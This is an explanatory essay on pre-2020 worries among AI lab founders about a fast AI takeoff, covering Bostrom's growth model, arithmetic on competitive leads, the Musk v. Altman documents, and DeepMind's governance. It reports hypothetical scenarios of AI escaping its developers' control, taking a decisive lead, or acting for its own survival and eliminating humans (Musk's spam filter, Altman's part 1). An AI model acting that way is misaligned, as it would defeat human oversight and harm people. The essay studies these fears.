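# Fears of a fast AI takeoff in the writing of AI lab founders before 2020

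## What a hard takeoff is, and where the founders' documents come from

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI that far surpasses them. Before 2020, several people who had founded AI companies, or would soon found one, worried about how long that transition would take. Some of them feared that a very fast takeoff would give control of the world to whoever reached that level first. Their companies are DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started in London in 2010 and sold to Google in 2014; OpenAI, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others announced as a nonprofit in December 2015; and Anthropic, which a group of former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Some of their writing about takeoff was public from the start, but much of the rest stayed in private email until Musk sued OpenAI in 2024.

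Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In 2015, Altman preferred the term superhuman machine intelligence (SMI), which sets a higher bar because the AI must surpass human intelligence. In a hard takeoff, also called a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within hours to months. A soft or slow takeoff takes years or decades, which gives other companies and governments time to catch up and respond. The usual mechanism behind a hard takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain helps produce the next.

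A hard takeoff raises two different fears. The first is that engineers may lose control of the machine if it improves faster than they can test it. The second is that an obedient machine would give its owner a unilateral advantage, a lead so large that one company, person or state could impose its will on everyone else. OpenAI's founders called the lasting form of this an "AGI dictatorship". Someone who mainly fears losing control of the machine will tend to want few and careful developers, while someone who mainly fears its owner will tend to want many.

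### From Good to Bostrom

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

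The argument implies that machines would keep improving, but it doesn't establish how quickly. Each machine might take ten years to design a better successor, or each improvement might be smaller than the one before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000. In a long exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a single project could pull away from the rest of the world in weeks or less. He drew part of his support from human evolution, since human brains are three or four times the size of chimpanzees' but humans have far more than three or four times their power over the world. Hanson replied that growth has mostly come from many small innovations, scattered across firms that trade with and copy one another, so that no one team outruns the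 whole economy. Much of their disagreement was about whether a team could keep its gains to itself long enough for them to compound.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, turned the dispute into a framework in *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's scheme the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. With I for intelligence, O for effort (Bostrom's "optimization power") and R for difficulty ("recalcitrance"):

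dI/dt = O / R

Recursive self-improvement means that the system itself supplies most of the effort, so a simple version lets O grow in proportion to I. What happens next depends on R:

- If R stays constant, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time.
- If R rises in proportion to I, because the easy gains go first, the two cancel and progress is a straight line. AI is improving AI the whole time and nothing explodes.
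- If R falls in proportion as I rises, every doubling takes half as long as the last, and the curve heads for infinity at a finite date. In practice it would run until it met some physical limit.

So recursive self-improvement doesn't imply a hard takeoff, which also needs either falling difficulty or exponential growth with a very short doubling time. In 2014, nobody had measured R anywhere near human level. Bostrom gave theoretical reasons why it might be low there, such as spare hardware that a better program could use at once, or a huge stock of text for a machine to read.

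Bostrom also divided the speeds differently. His fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, his moderate one months or years, and his slow one decades or centuries. A takeoff of three months is therefore hard by the definition above but only moderate by Bostrom's, so the phrase is ambiguous when a founder uses it without a number. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination, and he argued that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that a single project gets one. Musk and Altman both read the book and publicly recommended it within a year of its publication.

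### Why speed bears on control

A toy calculation shows why the length of the takeoff matters so much to the second fear. Suppose a leading company's capability doubles every D months, and a rival follows the same path six months behind. The leader's capability doubles 6/D times in six months, so it is always 2^(6/D) times the rival's.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader is ahead by a factor of |
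|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 |
| 1 week | 26 | about 67 million |

The lead is six months in every row. At one doubling a year, companies gain and lose leads like that all the time, but at one doubling a week, the same lead puts the rival about 26 doublings behind. To stay within a factor of two of the leader, a rival can be no more than one doubling time behind, which is one week in the last row.

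The lead also widens early. Suppose both companies have been doubling once a year when the leader finds a way to cut its doubling time to a week, and the rival will find the same thing six months later. After ten weeks, the leader has doubled ten times and the rival has grown by about 14 percent, so the leader's advantage has gone from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of more than 1,200. Outsiders would have had ten weeks to notice and act.

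All of this assumes that the rival's lag stays fixed, but it can shrink in several ways. Rivals can copy the leader by reading its papers, hiring away its staff and working backwards from its products. Openness, meaning the sharing of research papers, code or trained models, speeds up copying (sharing the benefits of AI is a separate matter, and a company can do either without the other). But copying takes time. If capability doubles weekly and rivals need a month to absorb what the leader publishes, the leader is still about twenty times ahead. Publication therefore narrows the gap much more in a slow race than in a fast one. Theft could close the gap immediately if the thief has the hardware to run what it stole.

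Growth may also reach a limit, because chips take time to make and experiments take time to run. If this stalls the leader, a rival on the same path catches up six months later. The danger then depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible before then.

The step from capability to power is the least rigorous part of the argument. Capability has no agreed unit, and a factor of 67 million in capability is not the same factor in control over territory, money or armies, which existing states already hold. Leaders also don't always press an advantage. The United States tested an atomic bomb 49 months before the Soviet Union did and did not use that time to take over the world. The calculation supports a conditional claim that if doubling times fall to weeks, an ordinary commercial lead becomes an extraordinary lead in capability. Whether they would fall that far depends on the earlier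 question about R, which arithmetic can't answer.

### How the documents came out

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and left the nonprofit in control. Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed the federal case, *Musk v. Altman*, that August. In it, he alleged that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business.

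Both sides then began to publish documents. Within a week of the first suit, OpenAI (2024) published a post called *OpenAI and Elon Musk* with a few old emails. A much larger set, from 2015 to 2018, became public in November 2024 as exhibits to Musk's federal filings. On December 13, 2024, OpenAI (2024) published *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, which arranges emails, text messages and a company registration in a timeline. The largest release came in early January 2026, when thousands of pages were unsealed. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) lists among them partial depositions (sworn testimony taken before trial) given in 2025 by Altman, Sutskever, Brockman and others.

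The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026 and lasted three weeks. On May 18 a nine-member jury took about two hours to reject Musk's claims. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), she accepted the verdict as the court's own and dismissed the case.

Musk lost because he had sued after the statute of limitations ran out. Counting back three years from the federal filing puts the cut-off in August 2021. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), Musk said he realized there had been a breach only in late 2022, when Microsoft made its $10 billion deal with OpenAI, while the defendants argued that OpenAI had spent his donations years before the cut-off. Events in 2019 also supported the defendants. OpenAI says it sent Musk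 its announcement of the capped-profit company in advance, and he asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm.

The jurors found that the claims were brought too late, so they did not decide whether anyone had breached a trust, whether Microsoft had helped, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against him. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports only this announcement, not a filing. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge expected such an appeal to be difficult to win.

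The verdict has no bearing on what the founders believed about takeoff. Nobody asked the jury about it, and the judge limited discussion of related subjects. Musk's side had engaged Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as an expert on AI safety. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers allowed Russell to testify that AI is transformative, that it carries substantial risks, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks. She excluded a fourth opinion, that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic, because it relied on other people's estimates of the odds of human extinction, which Russell did not adopt as his own, and because she judged that its likely prejudice outweighed its value. During the trial, Law360 reports, she repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about safety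 at length and refused to let counsel respond to jurors' questions about it. There might one day be a trial over AI damaging humanity, she said, but "that is not this trial". The case made the founders' emails public, but lawyers had little room to test the fears in them through cross-examination.

### How far to trust them

The litigants chose most of the documents that came out first, and chose them to help their own side win. In a March 2024 post, OpenAI quoted a January 2016 email from Sutskever about becoming less open over time, to show that Musk never expected OpenAI to publish everything. The quotation in the body of the post starts just after the sentence in which Sutskever gives the reason, which is the risk of a hard takeoff. OpenAI didn't conceal this, since it attached the email itself as a note, but someone who read only the post would learn about the policy without learning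 that fear of a hard takeoff was behind it.

Musk's lawyers also quoted selectively. In one filing, they wrote that Musk insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavor. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) quotes the call notes at greater length, and in them Musk asks how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would be a company, either a B-corp or a C-corp. The longer quotation clearly changes the meaning. But OpenAI also chose what to quote, from notes and Brockman's private journal, and it had every reason to present them favorably.

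Redactions remove more of the record. In a February 2016 exchange about how to build AI and how close DeepMind might be, black bars cover part of the first paragraph and all of the last. A long update from Sutskever in July 2017 ends in several blacked-out lines. In OpenAI's copy of a December 2018 email, Musk laments that humanity's future is in the hands of someone whose name is blacked out. Some of these redactions may hide only commercial trivia, though outsiders can't tell, but at least the last one bears directly on whom Musk feared.

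The exact wording of the surviving documents is not always certain. The founders' plainest warning about one-person control of AGI is in an email that Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman in September 2017, signed by himself and Brockman. In it, the two describe realizing they had made a mistake as they considered their final commitment. The court exhibit says they were considering it "given the non-solicit agreement" (a promise not to recruit away each other's staff). OpenAI's version, published a month after the exhibit, has "even the non-solicit agreement", in parentheses. The agreement is a reason for the commitment or its background in the exhibit, but part of the commitment itself in OpenAI's version. Retyping or a second draft could explain the difference. The warning about control is unaffected, but at least one of the two published copies is inexact, so any argument that depends on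 a single word of these documents needs to take both versions into account.

Much of the founders' thinking was never written down. Their emails often refer to phone calls. Brockman followed up on one in November 2015, and in July 2017 Musk proposed talking at the weekend about a "tentative game plan", while Sutskever left an idea about securing hardware to be discussed on a call. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that he would rather not put fundraising or hardware plans in email. If a founder's emails never mention takeoff in a given year, that is therefore only weak evidence that the founder had stopped worrying about it, since they may have discussed it in conversation.

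The depositions and trial testimony fill some of these gaps, but witnesses in 2025 and 2026 were describing events from seven to eleven years earlier, and they had a lot to gain or lose from how they described them. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. According to Heath, Sutskever held $4 billion in vested shares when OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in 2023. Musk had asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charitable arm, but he owned a competitor, xAI, and the judge's pretrial order called his credibility and possible financial incentives "directly at issue". Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no conclusive evidence and quoted the judge's view that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

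The date of a statement therefore matters a lot. Altman told the jury that he and his colleagues started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", AP reported. He was a defendant in 2026, and this account suited his defence. It is more credible because Sutskever and Brockman raised much the same worry in an email to Musk in September 2017, when doing so might have lost them their main funder. The email has its own slant, because they were negotiating over who would run the company, but they did not write it for a jury.

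## DeepMind's founders on superintelligence, 2008 to 2015

Shane Legg was writing publicly about superintelligence before DeepMind existed. In June 2008 he completed a doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would act optimally if it had unlimited computing power. Most of Legg's thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), is mathematics about agents of this kind, but in the last chapter he considers whether people could build a superintelligent machine and whether they should.

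### The last chapter of Legg's thesis

Legg argues only that nobody can rule out such machines, and that even a small chance of them deserves serious thought because the consequences would be immense.

Legg's main reason is that the human brain is probably far from the limit of what is possible. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 25 watts, while a large supercomputer of 2008 could draw 10 megawatts, or 400,000 times as much. Wires on a microchip were 20 times thinner than the brain's wiring and carried signals four million times faster. These comparisons are informative about components but offer very little guidance on how to assemble them into a mind, and Legg concedes that designing one could be beyond us.

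In his thesis, Legg considers three routes: scaling AIXI down until it runs on real computers, simulating the brain, and evolving intelligence artificially. He estimates that simulating the brain would take roughly 10^16 operations a second, based on about 10^14 synapses each firing up to 100 times a second. The fastest computer of the day managed 10^15. If his estimate was 100 times too low, the simulation would need 10^18, and Legg reckons a computer that fast was ten years away. Frontier, the first machine to reach 10^18 on the official benchmark, arrived in 2022, about four years later than he expected. He gives no date for AGI in the thesis and says that breakthroughs are impossible to predict.

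Legg predicts that after the first credible demonstration of general intelligence in a machine, people will "for sure" build a much larger and more powerful one "shortly thereafter". He then quotes Good on the intelligence explosion, without saying how long it would take. He wants preparation to start early because ethical debate moves slowly, and by the time AGI looks close it will be too late to have the debate properly.

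Legg ends the chapter by discussing power. He quotes Lord Acton's line that absolute power corrupts absolutely, and remarks that if anything ever approaches absolute power, a superintelligent machine would. He thinks Acton may have been too pessimistic about people, since "power amplifies intention" and the intention might be good. This discussion is very near the fear that later preoccupied OpenAI's founders, but Legg doesn't ask who would own the machine.

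### Legg's dates and probabilities

Legg gave dates on his blog, where he said his forecast for human-level AI had stayed roughly the same since 1999. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (Al Fin, 2009) reported one version of this forecast that December. In 2011 Legg answered a questionnaire for LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky had founded, and at the end of that year he restated the forecast on his blog.

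| Date | Legg's forecast for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| December 2009 | Around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 2018 to 2036 |
| 2011, questionnaire | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| December 31, 2011 | Log-normal distribution with mode 2025 and mean 2028 |

All of these put the middle of the forecast in the late 2020s, but they differ a good deal about how late AGI might be. A log-normal distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the late side. Its mean and mode are enough to fix its shape once there is a starting date. Counting in years from 2011, the mode is 14 and the mean is 17, and for a log-normal

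mean / mode = e^(3σ²/2)

which makes σ about 0.36. The median then falls in 2027 and the 90 percent point in about 2036, with less than a 1 percent chance that AGI takes until after 2050. In the questionnaire Legg had left 10 percent for that. So the central date was stable for years, but he doesn't seem to have worked out the tail with much care, and the numbers are best read as a considered hunch. He also made them conditional on nothing like a nuclear war getting in the way.

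In the December 2011 post he also predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. This would be a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had built learned systems for each of these abilities, but nobody had combined them all in one system. DeepMind's Gato came closest in 2022. It was a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and move a robot arm, but it could not process sound.

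### Did Legg predict a hard takeoff?

On October 31, 2009, Legg gave a talk in London to about 50 people and closed with a slide called the "Halloween Scenario". Wood (2009) described it two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would run at a petaflop (10^15 operations a second), researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (a kind of neural network), and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI. Some would get promising results and be given time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. There would be no practical theory of how to make such a system safe.

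Legg's slide described a one-time, thousandfold jump in hardware. In Wood's account, superintelligence "might suddenly come into being" at that point, which suggests a hard takeoff, but the word "suddenly" is Wood's. The gain in intelligence would depend on how well the algorithm used the extra computing power. If capability grew in proportion to computing power, it would double about ten times at once, but if each doubling of computing power added only a small fixed amount, the result might be a somewhat better version of the same system.

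In the 2011 questionnaire, Legg was asked how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into something massively superhuman within hours, within days, or within five years. He gave no probabilities and objected that "human level" was vague, since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. He suggested that the people who understood the system would probably scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine would then improve itself. He concluded that "we just don't know" how fast that later stage would be. It "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even ideal algorithms might get sharply diminishing returns from extra computing power.

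So Legg left the speed open. In Bostrom's later terms, he didn't know whether the difficulty of further improvement would fall or rise. He also put a human team in the middle of the process. Because the team would have to buy hardware, run experiments and sleep, this stage would probably take months at least, and somebody could decide to stop it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, held a similar view that year. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), with the Skype co-founder and DeepMind investor Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky doubted a hard takeoff and expected teams of people and computers to surpass unaided people first.

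Another of Legg's answers suggests that he still took a fast takeoff seriously. Asked in the questionnaire for the chance that badly done AI would cause human extinction, he said it depended on the time allowed. For extinction within about a year of human-level AI, he said he didn't know: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The figure assumes the AI is badly done, so it isn't his overall estimate of the chance of extinction. But for everyone to die within a year, either roughly human-level AI would have to be enough to kill them or the AI would have to become much more capable in that time. Someone who thought the chance of a fast takeoff was negligible would have little reason to go as high as 50 percent.

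Shane Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind. But he said purely abstract safety work would be "very shaky", because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, and he did not conclude that AGI research should wait for a theory of safety. Asked what milestone would mean that AGI was less than five years off, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer what it learned between them. DeepMind spent much of its early effort on learning games from raw perception. The system it described in *Nature* in February 2015 learned 49 Atari games from the pixels and the score, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so nothing transferred between them.

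### One careful project

Legg met Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, while both were working in neuroscience at University College London. The idea now most associated with DeepMind's founding is that one careful group should reach AGI well ahead of anyone else and slow down as it gets close. Most of the evidence for this is recent.

The best document from the time is a blog post that Legg wrote in August 2009, though it is partly evidence against a fear of fast takeoff. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes the post, in which Legg objected to the Singularity Institute because, in his view, it would trust only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct design. He called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it would almost certainly fail. Legg preferred a parent organization, run something like a venture capital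 firm, that would back several promising teams and drop the ones that stalled. Work on safety would continue in the background until one team began to make serious progress, when the focus would shift to making that team's design as safe as possible.

This was a plan for many designs within one organization. The parent would still decide which team went forward and when the focus moved to safety, much like the single careful project. The plan also contains an early version of slowing down near the end, although Legg speaks of a change of focus, not a pause. Its weak point is timing, because the parent has to recognize serious progress while it can still act, and Legg said two years later that he had no idea how much time there would be. He also did not explain what to do about teams outside the organization, even though his Halloween slide, two months later, included many of them.

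In the 2011 questionnaire he said awareness of AI risk was too low, but warned that raising it could be a "double edged sword", because large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

The main source on Hassabis is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). In a passage quoted in *Book review*, a LessWrong review of the book, Mallaby writes that Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research center to work on nothing else, an image that drew on the Manhattan Project and the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*. According to Mallaby, the idea came up in conversation from time to time. Mallaby uses "singleton" to mean a single project, whereas Bostrom coined it for a world with a single decision-making authority at the top. A lone project would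 become a singleton in Bostrom's sense only if it had a big enough lead and the people running it chose to use that lead.

On DeepMind's podcast in 2022, Hassabis also discussed slowing down. He described a "gray zone" near AGI in which developers might stop pushing performance and study their systems in minute detail, perhaps with help from the world's best mathematicians. He said he had long imagined this, but this later account is not evidence of what he told his colleagues in 2010.

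Hassabis and Suleyman were much more reassuring in public at the time. When the Atari paper came out in February 2015, Hassabis told reporters that there were real risks to bear in mind but that worrying technology was decades away. That is hard to reconcile with Legg's median estimate of 2028, then 13 years away. In June, Suleyman told a London conference that talk of existential risk had become a distraction from more immediate questions of ethics and safety, and described AI as a tool whose capabilities people would limit. Neither mentioned a single project. Both worked for Google by then and had reason to calm people down, so these remarks may understate their private concern.

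The later accounts may also be slanted. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. That is unusual access, but it means the book relies heavily on one man's memory of events in which he lost control of the race. Someone in that position might well remember having wanted cooperation all along. The plan for a single project is still believable, because it fits fairly well with the terms on which the founders sold their company.

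### The Google sale and the ethics board

DeepMind sold itself to Google in January 2014 mainly because AGI research was expensive. According to the *Book review*, Peter Thiel, an early backer, had stopped investing by late 2012, and Hassabis disliked the time that fundraising took. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after deciding that Mark Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind. Google seems to have won because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

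The founders did get safety terms in the sale to Google. *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction to the subject, puts the price at $400 million (some press reports went as high as $650 million) and says that DeepMind made an AI ethics board a condition of the sale. In a January 2015 interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Hassabis confirmed that the agreement included the board and said it also barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. He said that the board was still being formed and that he wanted it in place long before any problem came up. In 2019 the *Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported a much stronger term, an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" that would give the board control of any AGI DeepMind created. If the report is right, the founders had tried to address the second fear by contract, so that Google could own the company without automatically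 controlling its most dangerous product.

The board met in the summer of 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, with Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman among the guests. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, this was its only meeting, and Musk left thinking the whole thing was a sham. In December Musk and Altman announced OpenAI, with Hoffman among its funders. Hassabis was furious, according to the passages in the *Book review*. He felt that Musk and Hoffman had used what they heard about DeepMind's plans at the meeting to double-cross him. He may have had reason to object to how they behaved, but Altman had already suggested a rival lab to Musk in May, so the idea can't have come from the meeting.

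Google and DeepMind never disclosed who sat on the board, according to Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind*. In October 2017 DeepMind set up a research unit called Ethics and Society, with Bostrom as an adviser. The unit studied ethical questions but had no power over DeepMind, which funded it.

The founders then tried to get the power back by changing the company's legal form. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years and had proposed, among other things, a legal structure used by nonprofits. They thought a single corporation shouldn't control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring, and oversight of DeepMind's work went to a review board made up mostly of Google executives. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined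 lab.

According to The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don’t Know What They Are Doing*, a review of Mallaby's book, every governance experiment the book describes failed, including an independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work. Hassabis is more positive about the technical side. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) about the original plan, to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, he said that in broad terms it had gone "unbelievably well".

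### The case for a single leading lab

The argument for concentration is about time. A lab that is two years ahead can spend a year on testing and still finish first, while a lab that is two weeks ahead can't. A simple model shows how the number of competitors affects this. Suppose that each lab would reach AGI at a random moment in the next ten years, independently of the others and with every moment equally likely. With n labs, the average wait for the first arrival and the average gap between the first and the second are both

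10 / (n + 1) years

With two labs, the time until AGI and the winner's lead are each 40 months. With four labs, each is two years, and with nine, one year. Adding labs therefore makes AGI come sooner and shortens the winner's lead. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman reached a related result in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and disaster can become more likely when there are more teams or when teams know how far along the others are.

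Real labs aren't independent. They copy one another, which shrinks the gap, and one lab that gathered all the best people might arrive sooner than any of them would have separately. The leader also has to know it is ahead, or it won't dare to use its lead. A pause only helps if it comes early enough. If the takeoff might last days, the lab has to stop before its AI reaches human level, at a point nobody can identify with confidence.

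The more serious problem is that having a single lab eases the first fear, losing control of the machine, but worsens the second, because removing rivals buys time for safety and also removes everyone who could resist the winner. The plan then depends on the people in charge and whoever can overrule them. According to *The Infinity Man*, another review of the book, Mallaby's portrait of Hassabis seems meant to reassure readers that they would rather he reached AGI first than Musk or Altman. Even if they would, Hassabis could leave, change his mind or lose an argument with his employer. In 2014 he gave Google the final say over his budget, and the attempts to regain some control over AGI ended in 2021 when Google refused.

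Outside board members had to understand the technology and hear DeepMind's plans to judge whether it was being careful, but some of the people who cared enough to do this in 2015 were also able to start a competitor. DeepMind could have kept its secrets by choosing members with less money and ambition, but they would also have had less power to oppose Google.

A single project also lasts only as long as everyone else agrees to stay out. Mallaby leans towards thinking a race was inevitable, while his LessWrong reviewer is unconvinced and points out that hostile states have cooperated on nuclear weapons. But Hassabis had no treaty or government behind him, and once OpenAI existed he could do little more than argue, as he did in an email to Musk a few weeks after the launch. Musk had seen DeepMind's safety arrangements from the inside and did not trust them. People who feared Google or Hassabis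 saw DeepMind's lead itself as the danger.

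## What Musk and Altman wrote in public in 2014 and early 2015

Musk was warning people about AI a year before he attended the meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had invested in DeepMind and in Vicarious, a start-up trying to build a computer that thinks like a person, mainly to keep an eye on AI. When the hosts asked what anyone could do about the danger, he said he didn't know. In August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He also hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, though he thought it "increasingly probable" that they were. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

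In October, Isaacson interviewed Musk at a *Vanity Fair* conference. *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) quotes Musk as doubting that "anyone realizes how quickly artificial intelligence is advancing". The research firm Emerj, which catalogued Musk's statements on AI, transcribes "anyone" as "most people" and adds that progress was faster than almost anyone realized, "even within Silicon Valley". In both versions, Musk says AI is advancing faster than people realize but doesn't say how fast.

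His example was a spam filter capable of recursive self-improvement, which concludes that eliminating humans is the surest way to stop spam. An ordinary spam filter can't hurt anyone, so the example depends on the program improving enormously before anyone steps in. Later that month, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he said AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" and that developing it was "summoning the demon". According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was also increasingly inclined to favor national and perhaps international regulation. In all of these remarks he feared losing control of the machine and didn't mention what its owner might do with it.

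### Five years, or ten at most

In November 2014 a comment under Musk's name appeared on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers discuss one another's essays. It disappeared within minutes, according to Business Insider's *ELON MUSK*, but readers had copied it, and the text survives in the LessWrong thread *Musk on AGI Timeframes*.

Musk wrote that AI was "growing at a pace close to exponential", and that he was not referring to narrow AI. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in "the five year timeframe", or "10 years at most". He wrote that the leading companies thought they could control digital superintelligences and stop bad ones from escaping onto the internet, but that this "remains to be seen".

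One person in the thread thought the comment must be a hoax, because "10 years at most" sounded too confident for Musk. His representatives confirmed that it was real. Bednar, writing for the news site redOrbit, reported that Musk had emailed it to Edge's founder, John Brockman, without intending it for publication, and that he planned to write something longer. The comment is therefore better evidence of what Musk believed than his conference remarks, since he wasn't addressing an audience.

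It is a weak forecast. Something that doubles every thirty years is growing exponentially, so "close to exponential" doesn't imply a date. To get a date, Musk would have needed a doubling time, a measure of how capable AI already was and some idea of how capable it had to be before it became dangerous. He gave none of these, nor did he give a probability for the risk.

Musk appealed to his own access. "Unless you have direct exposure to groups like Deepmind," he wrote, "you have no idea" how fast things are moving. Readers couldn't check this, and his access was less direct than it had been. His stake in DeepMind had ended when Google bought the company in January, so whatever he knew by November was either ten months old or came from personal contacts. Someone in the thread guessed that he had been talking to Legg. Even if Musk got his sense of urgency from Legg, the log-normal forecast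 that Legg published at the end of 2011 doesn't support "10 years at most". It implies only about a 3 percent chance of human-level AI by November 2019, and a little under 30 percent by November 2024.

Bostrom's book can't be the source of the date either. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) describes Musk's public comments as apparently "heavily informed" by *Superintelligence*. But Bostrom thought nobody had good grounds for confidence about when AGI would come. In a survey of AI experts that he and Vincent Müller ran in 2013, the median estimates were a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2022 and 50 percent by 2040.

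Musk's ten years ended in November 2024, and no superintelligence had escaped. In April 2024 he still expected AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2024). Some people in the thread suggested that milder events, such as mass unemployment in transport and retail, might count as "seriously dangerous". Those readings would be generous, because Musk had excluded narrow AI and was writing about superintelligences.

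In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, for research on AI safety. He also twice recommended a long essay on superintelligence by the blogger Tim Urban. In the part published on Wait But Why (2015), Urban imagines intelligence as a staircase. A machine might take years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to the next one up, but only hours per step once it is two steps above humans. This is a very hard takeoff, but Urban also reports that most of the experts in the Müller and Bostrom survey considered a fast takeoff unlikely. Their median answer gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance of arriving within two years of AGI and a 75 percent chance within thirty.

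Musk seems to have disagreed with them. By Emerj's account, he said at the Boao Forum in China in March 2015 that he expected AI to move rapidly past human level at about the time it reached it. He compared AI to nuclear research, where "releasing the energy is easy" and containing it is hard. According to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), he wanted "vastly more effort" to go into making AI safe than into advancing it.

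### Altman on the greatest threat

In early 2015, Altman ran Y Combinator, which funds and advises start-ups, and had no AI company. He wrote about AI on his personal blog. He had planned a single post on what to do about machine intelligence, but after a few people read drafts, he decided he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid of it. Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) appeared in late February and the second part in early March.

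He opened part 1 by calling SMI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone, as SMI could. Legg had ranked the same two dangers in the same order in 2011.

Altman writes that an SMI pursuing some other goal might remove people without any ill will, much as people wash their hands without hating bacteria, because most goals could use resources that people are using. He expects that someone will eventually tell a program to survive and reproduce, and that survival would help with many other goals anyway. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had also learned that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted.

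Altman suggests that astronomers may see no sign of alien life because biological intelligence always builds machine intelligence, which wipes it out. But the machines ought then to be visible, so he adds that they decide "for some reason" to make themselves undetectable. The theory works only if every one of them does so, and he doesn't say why they would.

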